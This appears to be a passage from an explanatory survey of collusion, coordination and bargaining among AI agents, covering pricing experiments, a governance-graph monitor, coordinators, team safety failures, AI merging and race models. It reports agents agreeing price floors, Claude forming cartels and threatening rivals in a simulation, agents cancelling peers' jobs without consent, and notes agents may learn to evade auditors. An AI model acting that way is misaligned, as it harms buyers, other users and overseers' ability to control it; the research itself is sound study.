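The sellers face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A fine above 112.50 for making 30 units would hold the cartel together. Repetition would also hold it together if the chance of another round were at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the earlier example.

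The buyers don't appear in the table. They pay 15 more for each of the 45 units they still buy, which costs them 675 a round. They also go without 15 units that they valued at more than 40, which costs them another 112.50. They lose 787.50 in total, while the sellers gain only 225.

Now suppose server overloads cost each seller 112.50 a round. A rota that ends the overloads gains each seller the same amount as the cartel would, but buyers still get 60 units at a price of 40. If a seller can also gain 112.50 by jumping the queue, the rota and the cartel are stable under the same conditions, and nobody could distinguish them by looking only at the sellers' gains.

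The cartel is collusion because its members profit by charging buyers more, whereas the rota's members profit by ending waste. A rota would also be collusion if it gave each seller only enough server time to process 22.5 orders, because that would raise prices just as the cartel does. An agreement can harm an outsider without being collusion. If the rota lets A and B cut their prices, a third seller may lose customers to them, but the buyers gain.

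### Agents that set prices

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they soon colluded. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

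The price floors are a clear case of explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate. Matching prices to the penny without communicating may be tacit collusion, but it is weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price when they compete hard. In this game that price would be close to 10, but Anthropic's account doesn't include the price the agents settled on.

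Much simpler pricing software may already have raised prices in real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onward. Adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted the software.

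High prices can also persist without anyone defending them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, define collusion more narrowly, counting high prices only if sellers punish a rival that cheats. To test this, they copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare what its rival does in the two versions. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that enforces the high price will cut its price too, while a rival acting out of habit will stay at 1.81.

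Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that copied its prices, and it learned to charge nearly the monopoly price but ignored price cuts. When they trained the same model against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match cuts in full in four of nine runs. Both kinds of agent earned about the same cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves, so looking only at prices and profits would have misled Tran and Yu about how the agents responded to price cuts. Of the nine models they prompted but did not train, only one punished price cuts.

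Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers form a cartel or charge it out of habit, so a test based on harm should cover both. The remedy, however, depends on which it is. A single seller that starts undercutting can keep the customers it wins if nobody punishes price cuts, but if the others do, someone has to protect the first seller to cut.

### Institutional AI

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to govern a market in which AI agents tend to collude. Two firms make the same two products. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see the past 30 rounds and keep notes.

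If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

The agents had no rules under the first regime. Under the second, each agent's prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing up products and restricting production to raise prices. The notice also warned that the authorities might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it.

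The third regime used a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them, and what each move costs. One program, the Oracle, looks for signs of collusion in the firms' output, such as concentration, specialisation, and sudden changes in the same direction. If a sign crosses a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case. Another program, the Controller, checks that the graph permits a move and carries it out:

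1. An active firm first receives a public warning, which costs nothing.
2. If the problem continues, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, which can rise to 75% and then 100%.
3. As a last resort, the Controller suspends the firm, which then can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Firms can also regain good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of improvement earn a credit that lowers a fine by one level. Each agent receives a notice every round with both firms' status and advice on how to recover.

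The Controller records every step in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Each entry includes a code computed from the rules, and the code would no longer match if someone altered the rules later. An auditor can therefore check which rules applied and whether the Controller followed them.

As with overfishing, a fine deters a firm only if the expected fine exceeds the gain. Dividing the market adds about 356 a round to a firm's profit. A 35% fine takes 630 of the 1,800, so it deters the firm only if the firm expects to pay it more than 56% of the time. If the fine is 100%, a 20% chance of paying it is enough.

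The researchers ran each regime 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They measured market concentration by summing the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. They also measured specialisation, which is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. They compared both measures with the competitive equilibrium and combined them into a collusion rating from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

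| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average rating in all six pairings. The prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the rating of paired Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised that of paired GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

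### Why the prohibition did less

A prohibition does not change the payoffs. Each agent's prompt still included the instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and dividing the market still paid 356 more per round than competing.

But the regimes differed in more than their penalties. Under the graph, agents received fresh feedback every round, including advice to diversify across products, while the prohibition never changed. Some of the improvement may have come from this advice. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

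Other experiments show that instructions can reduce collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion in a pricing game, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of the goods. The same model's rating rose under the written prohibition, so the effect of an instruction seems to depend heavily on its wording and on the market. Perhaps it is easier to see how to avoid collusion when setting a price than when choosing which products to make.

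In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared a warning with a financial penalty in simulations using DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were measured on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With the prompt that led to the highest prices, the index was 0.57 without intervention, 0.24 when the prompt warned agents that someone was monitoring the market, and 0.08 when the simulation deducted damages that grew with the amount of overcharging. The agents never learned the formula for the damages, so they were apparently responding to lower profits. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven runs per condition.

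Penalties don't always work either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines from a "warden" agent barely changed the prices set by a small reasoning model, which fell from 1.67 to 1.64. Telling the same model to avoid collusion raised its average price to 1.90 and lowered its profits, which left both buyers and sellers worse off.

Even a well-worded prohibition works only if firms put it in their agents' prompts. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to include it, and that outsiders may be unable to check whether they did.

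### An enforcer that sees every move

The Oracle read each firm's exact output in every round. Enforcement was frequent, with 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Real firms seldom publish their output, so a regulator would have to rely on what they report or what a trading platform records. If the regulator could check one round in four, only the 100% fine would be large enough to deter a firm from dividing the market. The log couldn't correct false figures supplied by firms, because it only protects records from later changes.

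The study also used concentration and specialisation both to decide whom to fine and to judge the results, but these measures can miss a cartel. If each firm made 30 units of each product, both prices would be 70, the same as when the firms divide the market completely. Each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. But concentration and specialisation would be below the competitive level, so the cartel's rating would be 0. The Oracle might still catch it, because it also looks for firms whose output stays too similar.

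An outcome that is good for buyers can also score badly on these measures. In the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues that this study builds on, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Total output of each product is then 85 and the price is 57.50, which is below the competitive price of 63, yet the study would classify this as severe collusion.

The results are therefore strong evidence that enforcement changes what agents do, but much weaker evidence that it helps buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report the firms' profits but not the prices buyers paid. Profits fell by 16% under the graph, but part of that drop came from the fines.

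### Allowing the rota but not the cartel

Premise 5 of the argument is that cooperation among AI systems does not harm outsiders. The mechanisms that make cooperation rational can't guarantee this, because they work on the members' payoffs, which may be the same in a rota and a cartel. A private channel, a binding contract or a mediator helps the two sellers organize either one.

Weakening these tools makes both the cartel and the rota harder to sustain. In Keppo and colleagues' model, applied to the example above, if the sellers notice cheating only with probability ρ, the cartel holds only if the chance of another round is at least 1/(1 + ρ). If they notice half of all cheating, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and it rises to 2/3 for the rota as well. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) likewise warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that restricting communication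 between agents also hinders legitimate cooperation.

Training involves a similar trade-off. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude began to form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to protect Claude from exploitation by other agents. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared.

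To permit the rota and block the cartel, a rule has to depend on more than the members' payoffs. One approach is to restrict what agents may agree on. A platform could enforce contracts about server time but refuse any that mention prices, output or customers, much as antitrust law limits agreements between companies. The platform would also have to check that the slots in a rota add up to the server's full capacity, or sellers could use the rota to limit output.

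Such a rule doesn't stop agents from matching prices without an agreement. A platform can make that harder by limiting what sellers publish. Idowu and colleagues cite container shipping, where the European Commission made companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to. But Anthropic's agents matched prices on a listings board, which buyers also need to compare offers.

Another approach is to give the affected outsiders a veto. Christoffersen and colleagues' model lets any party veto a contract, and the cartel would fail under that rule if the buyers counted as a party. They would want at least 787.50 to accept it, but the sellers gain only 225. The rota would pass without any payment. However, real markets may have thousands of buyers, who would need a representative. That representative could also block the rota until the sellers handed over part of what they save.

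Outsiders can also enter the market. If the cartel keeps making 45 units, a third seller with the same costs earns the most by making 22.5. The price then falls to 32.50, the same as if all three competed. But the newcomer would earn 506.25 as a competitor and 675 as an equal member of a larger cartel, so it has a reason to join.

In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, where agents could not communicate, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Prices with two sellers were lower, at 7% above the competitive level, when one of them could see much less of the market data. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's prices.

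Garra's entrant could not join a cartel because it chose its prices at random around the old competitive level. After it entered, the other sellers' prices fell below the new competitive level in every run. Some of that drop came from ordinary competition, since a third seller would have lowered prices even without collusion.

Regulators can also audit outcomes by comparing prices and output with what competition would produce. This measures the harm directly, so it would catch both a rota that limits output and a cartel that spreads its production evenly. But it requires a good estimate of the competitive price, and Idowu and colleagues note that there may not be one for new kinds of markets. As with any form of monitoring, agents may also learn to avoid whatever the auditor measures.

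Finding high prices in an audit doesn't bring them down. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, under which the platform compensates the first seller to cut its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate. In the example above, a cartel member gains 112.50 in the round when it cheats and normally loses 112.50 in every later round. The rule removes the later losses, so cheating is profitable however long the sellers expect to deal with one another. The rule doesn't affect the rota, because a seller can jump the queue without cutting its price.

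If the rule works, the cartel breaks down at once and the platform never has to pay. But sellers could abuse it by taking turns cutting prices and retaliating, so the guarantee must be large enough to break up a cartel but not so large that this abuse is more profitable than honest trade.

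## Common coordinators and jointly controlled systems

Central direction is an alternative to fines, contracts and coalitions, which all leave each agent to make its own decisions. It comes in three degrees. Separate agents can keep working for their own users under a leader. A single agent, called a coordinator, can serve all the users. Or several owners can build one system together and agree in advance how far it will pursue each owner's goal. Leaders and coordinators have to work out what to do as events unfold, whereas the mediators described earlier followed a fixed plan in a single game.

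### One agent for each user or one for all

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared coordinators with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, each with too few resources for everyone to get what they wanted. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, when the separate agents could message one another.

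| Setting | Shared resource | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing jobs | Token budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Software release | Machines that test code | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | Appointment calendar | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% |
| Personal assistants | Group order or booking | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the teams' rate |

The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the highest possible value. In the clinic, success meant booking an urgent patient in time and rebooking the displaced patient. In the last setting, it meant that the final order met one user's particular request, such as having only a side dish.

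The gap was widest for the token budget. In one scenario, four researchers have queued 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. One researcher's jobs are evidence for a product launch, another's are for a paper, a third's are routine checks, and the fourth's can wait until Friday. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after about five hours with at least 90 jobs unfinished, because those jobs each take 15 hours. A sensible plan would run all 40 launch jobs (72 million tokens) and five of the ten paper jobs (27 million), and cancel the rest.

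Teams seldom made such cuts. Without messages, they achieved only 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Larger teams did worse, and a smaller share of their agents ever acted. For Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some jobs had to be cancelled, but no agent had the authority to do it. GPT and Qwen agents did make cuts, but often to other agents' jobs. They stopped or shrank a peer's job without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher.

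A coordinator has that authority, and it also knows what every user needs. Anthropic measured the value of this knowledge separately. It divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. After discussing the decision, groups running most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, while groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

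In the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. When an Opus 5 team failed to book such a patient in time, one of its agents had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so missing information was not the main problem, at least for Opus 5. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are above the coordinators' scores, although the coordinators worked without these instructions. Separate agents with a good procedure may therefore not need a coordinator.

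### Why a leader helped with budgets but not with group orders

In the token-budget scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a leader with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of leader outscored leaderless teams of every size. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, they also outscored the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. That comparison favors the leaders, because the researchers told them to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone."

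In the software release, the results depended heavily on such instructions. Four code changes had to pass tests before a deadline, but there was time for only three. In the hardest scenario, which had a single test machine, leaderless teams achieved 65% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a leader with no guidance lowered these scores to 38% and 44%. The scores were 95% and 96% when the researchers gave the leader and all the agents the release manager's priority list and the leader began by dropping the last change on it. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents reached 97% with the list alone, and Sonnet 5 agents reached 95% with the list and an instruction to drop the last change. These results come from about five runs each, but the differences are large. The teams lacked a shared ranking, and a leader helped when it supplied one.

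Group orders failed for a different reason. The user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before reading its queued messages. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference, presumably because a leader can also order too early. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs, 47% respected the request with a leader and 46% with no change. The figure rose to 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

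So a leader helps when nobody is deciding, and a check before the final step helps when somebody decides too soon.

All of these users were honest about their needs. One researcher admitted that the checks were routine, and another said that Friday would be fine. Rival firms would have a reason to exaggerate, as on the free server, so they would need to bid for priority or agree on the ranking beforehand.

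### Diffusion of responsibility

Even agents with the same owner and goal can neglect what no single agent is responsible for. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents sometimes behave less safely than one agent running the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

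In one task, a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 people. That alone brought the average cost to $1,445, which forced the agents to choose which target to miss.

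Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by a team than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 points with two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability was therefore a poor predictor of how safely a team of its copies would behave.

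Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole system, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents' average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The same analysis explained much less of the gap on the news task.

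The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. The lead alone helped on most models. The document alone helped modestly, apparently by making each agent more cautious, since it did not lead to more testing. Group chat helped some models but not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety.

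### A chief executive that made little difference

Anthropic found much less benefit from hierarchy when it had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms had instructions to form teams as they saw fit, others had a list of teams to form, and in the rest a "CEO" agent assigned work to the others. The form of organization made little difference, and the games were bad in all three versions.

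The choice of model mattered more. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed nearly a thousand changes to the code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

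The contrast with the safety lead may arise because a leader can only bring a team up to the level its best member could reach alone. A single agent can build a fairly safe sepsis classifier, but Anthropic says current models have poor taste in games, and a CEO running the same model has the same limitation. Another possible reason is that the CEO had authority but no standard to apply, much like the leader with no guidance in the software release, whereas a safety lead could run the classifier and count the missed cases. Anthropic did not test either explanation.

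### Bargaining over what a shared system will do

A leader or coordinator still needs someone to tell it whose work matters most. If the owners are rivals, they have to negotiate this, and the standard theory of such negotiations comes from the mathematician John Nash. In 1950, Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable bargain. It leaves no way to make one party better off without making another worse off, gives parties in identical positions identical gains, does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and stays the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. The only bargain that meets all four maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

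Suppose firms A and B could share a system that runs for 10 hours a day. Each hour spent on A's work is worth 2 points to A, and each hour on B's work is worth 1 point to B. With separate systems, A would get 4 points and B would get 2. If the shared system spends t hours on A's work, the product of their gains is

(2t − 4)(8 − t),

which is highest at t = 5. A then gets 10 points and B gets 5. Spending all 10 hours on A's work would produce the highest total, 20 points, but B would get nothing and would do better with its own system.

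The result depends on what each firm could do alone. If A could get 8 points from a separate system instead of 4, the best value of t would be 6, so B would lose an hour a day. A therefore gains by exaggerating what it could get alone. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) leaves this problem open. A could also improve its position by building a stronger system before the talks. If both firms do that, they resume the race that sharing was supposed to avoid.

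### Values handshakes

Some writers have suggested that advanced AI systems might strike such bargains themselves, by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge. Trading involves haggling and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to replace them both.

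LessWrong's *Values handshakes* illustrates the idea with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They rewrite themselves as a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix instead of fighting. If the resources at stake are worth 100 and a war would destroy 20, fighting would give them 48 and 32 on average, while merging would give them 60 and 40. The merged AI can also use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

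*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that merging could let AIs cooperate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. This is still speculation. Current models don't have explicit formulas for their goals that could be combined in a 60-40 ratio, so two of them would have to train a successor together. Each would also need an enforceable promise that the other would hand over its resources. If the AIs have owners, a merger would need the owners' consent, like the tournaments between the Mythos 5 agents.

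### Why weight shifts to the better forecaster

Owners could instead design a shared system. The obvious design gives each owner's goal a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum, as the economist John Harsanyi recommended. Critch showed that this design can be inefficient when the owners disagree about what will happen.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets 20 points from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but a robot that gives their points fixed, equal weights will never follow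 it, because two halves are worth 40 points in total and a whole cake only 30.

The general result takes four steps.

1. Before the system starts, the owners want a plan that neither could improve on, by its own forecasts, without making it worse for the other. Any such plan maximises a weighted sum of what A expects to get and what B expects to get, for some starting weights.
2. What an owner expects to get is an average over everything the system might observe. Each possible observation counts in proportion to the probability that the owner gives it.
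3. Once the system has observed something, its next actions affect only the part of the sum that belongs to that observation. In this part, A's goal has A's starting weight multiplied by the probability that A gave to the observation, and likewise for B.
4. The system should therefore act on these new weights, rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each. A gave a probability of 0.8 to what happened, and B gave it 0.2. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If A and B again give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to what happens next, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. If A and B always make the same forecasts, the weights never change, and Harsanyi's rule is correct.

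Critch compares this to settling a bet. Like most bets, it depends on a disagreement in which at least one party is wrong. Alice and Bob together expect 54 points, but the robot will hand out only 30. If the cake is equally likely to be either colour, each gets 15 on average, which is less than an equal split would give them. The theory assumes that each knows the other's forecast and still disagrees. If Bob has seen the cake, Alice should change her forecast instead of betting.

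An efficient plan can also be unfair. As Critch notes, a plan that serves only one owner is efficient, so the owners still have to bargain over the starting weights.

### Would the losing owner honour the deal?

Both owners have reason to accept the plan at the start, but the one whose forecasts fail may regret it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the owners stay willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

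Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small version of such a system and tracked the losing owner's expected reward. An agent crossed a simulated frozen lake on which its two owners wanted it to reach different goals. The first owner believed that every move would work as intended, and the second believed that one move in five would slip. The agent initially headed for the second owner's goal. After eight moves without a slip, it turned towards the first owner's goal, and the second owner's expected reward fell sharply. In another run, the lake really was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first owner had given this a probability of zero, so that owner's weight in the agent's decisions dropped permanently to zero.

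Suppose A and B share 10 units of compute, value every unit equally, and are each 80% sure of being right about some future event. The efficient plan gives all 10 units to whoever is right, because that owner's weight is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2. Each owner expects 8 units, compared with 5 from an equal split. But the loser gets nothing under this plan, so it would leave if it could recover 3 units by withdrawing its chips.

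Both owners would keep to a smaller bet. If the loser always keeps 3 units and the winner gets 7, each owner expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2 units, which is still better than 5, and the loser gains nothing by leaving. An exit fee could also keep the loser in the deal, if someone could collect it.

The timing of an agreement also matters. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals over who will hold wealth and power after AI matches people's general abilities. Such deals work like insurance, so both sides can gain only while neither knows who will pull ahead. But an early deal commits people before they have had time to reflect on what they want.

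### Concentrated power and single points of failure

The more one system directs the others, the more the outcome depends on that system. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that if one powerful AI came to dominate the world, the future would depend on whether its goals matched human interests. *The polarity problem* suggests that humanity would probably be safer with several powerful AIs than with one.

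These warnings barely apply to a coordinator that only divides a token budget, since its users can remove it. They apply much more to a system that rival companies or states build to replace their own. Critch and Russell respond that separate systems may be worse, because rivals in a race have less time to make them safe. A race could also end with one dominant system controlled by a single owner, whereas a shared system could require every owner's approval for major changes.

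Joint control protects only the owners. If the two sellers in the cartel example let one system maximise their combined profit, buyers would pay the cartel price, and the sellers would not need to police each other. To protect outsiders, the system's goal would have to give weight to their interests, or a regulator would need the power to change that goal. Stability also conflicts with safety, because a system strong enough to stop a losing owner from leaving may also be strong enough to resist correction.

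The other danger is that one mistake by a coordinator affects everyone at once. Separate agents protect against this less than they seem to, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

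Rival firms may use different models, though, and a common coordinator would remove that variety. An operator can limit the damage by keeping a simple fallback that doesn't depend on the coordinator. On the 20-teraflop server, the fallback could be the fixed quota of 4 teraflops per agent, applied whenever the coordinator stopped responding or tried to hand out more than 20 teraflops.

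## Treaties among AI companies and states

Companies can overrule any arrangement their agents make with one another. A company has a strong reason to do so if the arrangement slows it down in a race to build the most powerful AI.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A disaster leaves every team with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

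Suppose A is ahead of B by Δ and chooses safety s. B can let A win and expect s(1 − e). Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, win the race, and expect almost s − Δ. B accepts defeat only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

A therefore chooses a safety level no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. If neither team has a lead, both choose a safety level of zero.

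More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best team and the second best tends to shrink. If enmity is 1, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and all teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risks fall to 50% and 80%, because a team close behind can't tell how little safety it must give up to win. Publishing how capable each company's models are could therefore make a race more dangerous, unless the companies also agree on limits.

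Agreements between agents don't make the owners less hostile, and they can shrink the leader's lead. If A keeps an agreement that slows it by 0.1 and B drops out, A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, and so does the amount of safety it can maintain without falling behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* considers a remedy at the owners' level, in which companies would commit in advance to give away much of any enormous profits. This would narrow the gap between winning and losing.

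*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a very large disaster may not frighten everyone into stopping. In its model, competitors who fear coming second race however large the shared catastrophe would be. For example, if B will launch a system with a 10% risk of disaster whatever A does, and A's own system would carry the same risk, A faces that 10% whether it races or not. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect A's decision, which depends only on the prize.

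*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes rivals more likely to race, so a state that cares only about itself should hold back. In the matrix from the first section, A gets 3 by racing alone and 2 if both hold back. If racing alone also brings a chance q of ending up with nothing, A does better to race alone only when 3(1 − q) is more than 2, which means q is below a third. If q is above a third, A prefers to hold back as long as B does. But if B races, A still does better to race than to hold back and get 0, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Two states in that position need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert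 and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Whether states hold back therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous their leaders believe winning the race to be.

### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small

No court can make a major state keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what treaties can achieve when states must enforce them themselves. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving it and the members want to carry it out.

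Suppose ten states can each show restraint, for example by limiting the size of their training runs. Each state that does so loses 2.5 points but adds 1 point to every state's payoff, including its own.

| States that hold back | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

Only a treaty with three members is stable. If one of them leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop too, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth state would not join, because it gets 3 outside the treaty and 1.5 inside. For the same reason, any member of a treaty of four would gain by leaving, since the other three would continue. The treaty of three is worth 22.5 to all ten states together, compared with 75 for full membership. This problem differs from an empty core because a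 state outside the treaty still benefits from what the members do.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a general rule for this kind of game. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit of one act of restraint. Here that ratio is 2.5, so three states join. More states join when full cooperation would gain them less. If restraint cost 8.5 instead, nine states would join, but even full membership would bring each state only 1.5.

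The earlier results on repetition suggest that states that deal with each other for decades should do better than this. Barrett replies that states can renegotiate. Suppose all ten agree that when one cheats, the other nine will stop holding back until the cheater has made amends by holding back alone. Each of the nine gets 1 during the punishment, but would get 7.5 if they forgave the cheater at once. They will want to forgive, so a state that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. With three members, the two that punish get 1 each, compared with 0.5 if they forgive, so they carry out the punishment. The limit is again three members.

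Barrett also asked what would change if states always kept the treaties they signed. In this example, nothing would change, because states would still be free not to sign.

Real treaties are larger than this. According to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, environmental agreements have 25 members on average, and more than three quarters have more than five. Karp and Simon point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (2012) that the consensus on small coalitions came from particular formulas. Another possible reason is that large treaties often require little. In the first period of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of only 5% from their 1990 levels.

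### Thresholds, penalties, payments and inspections

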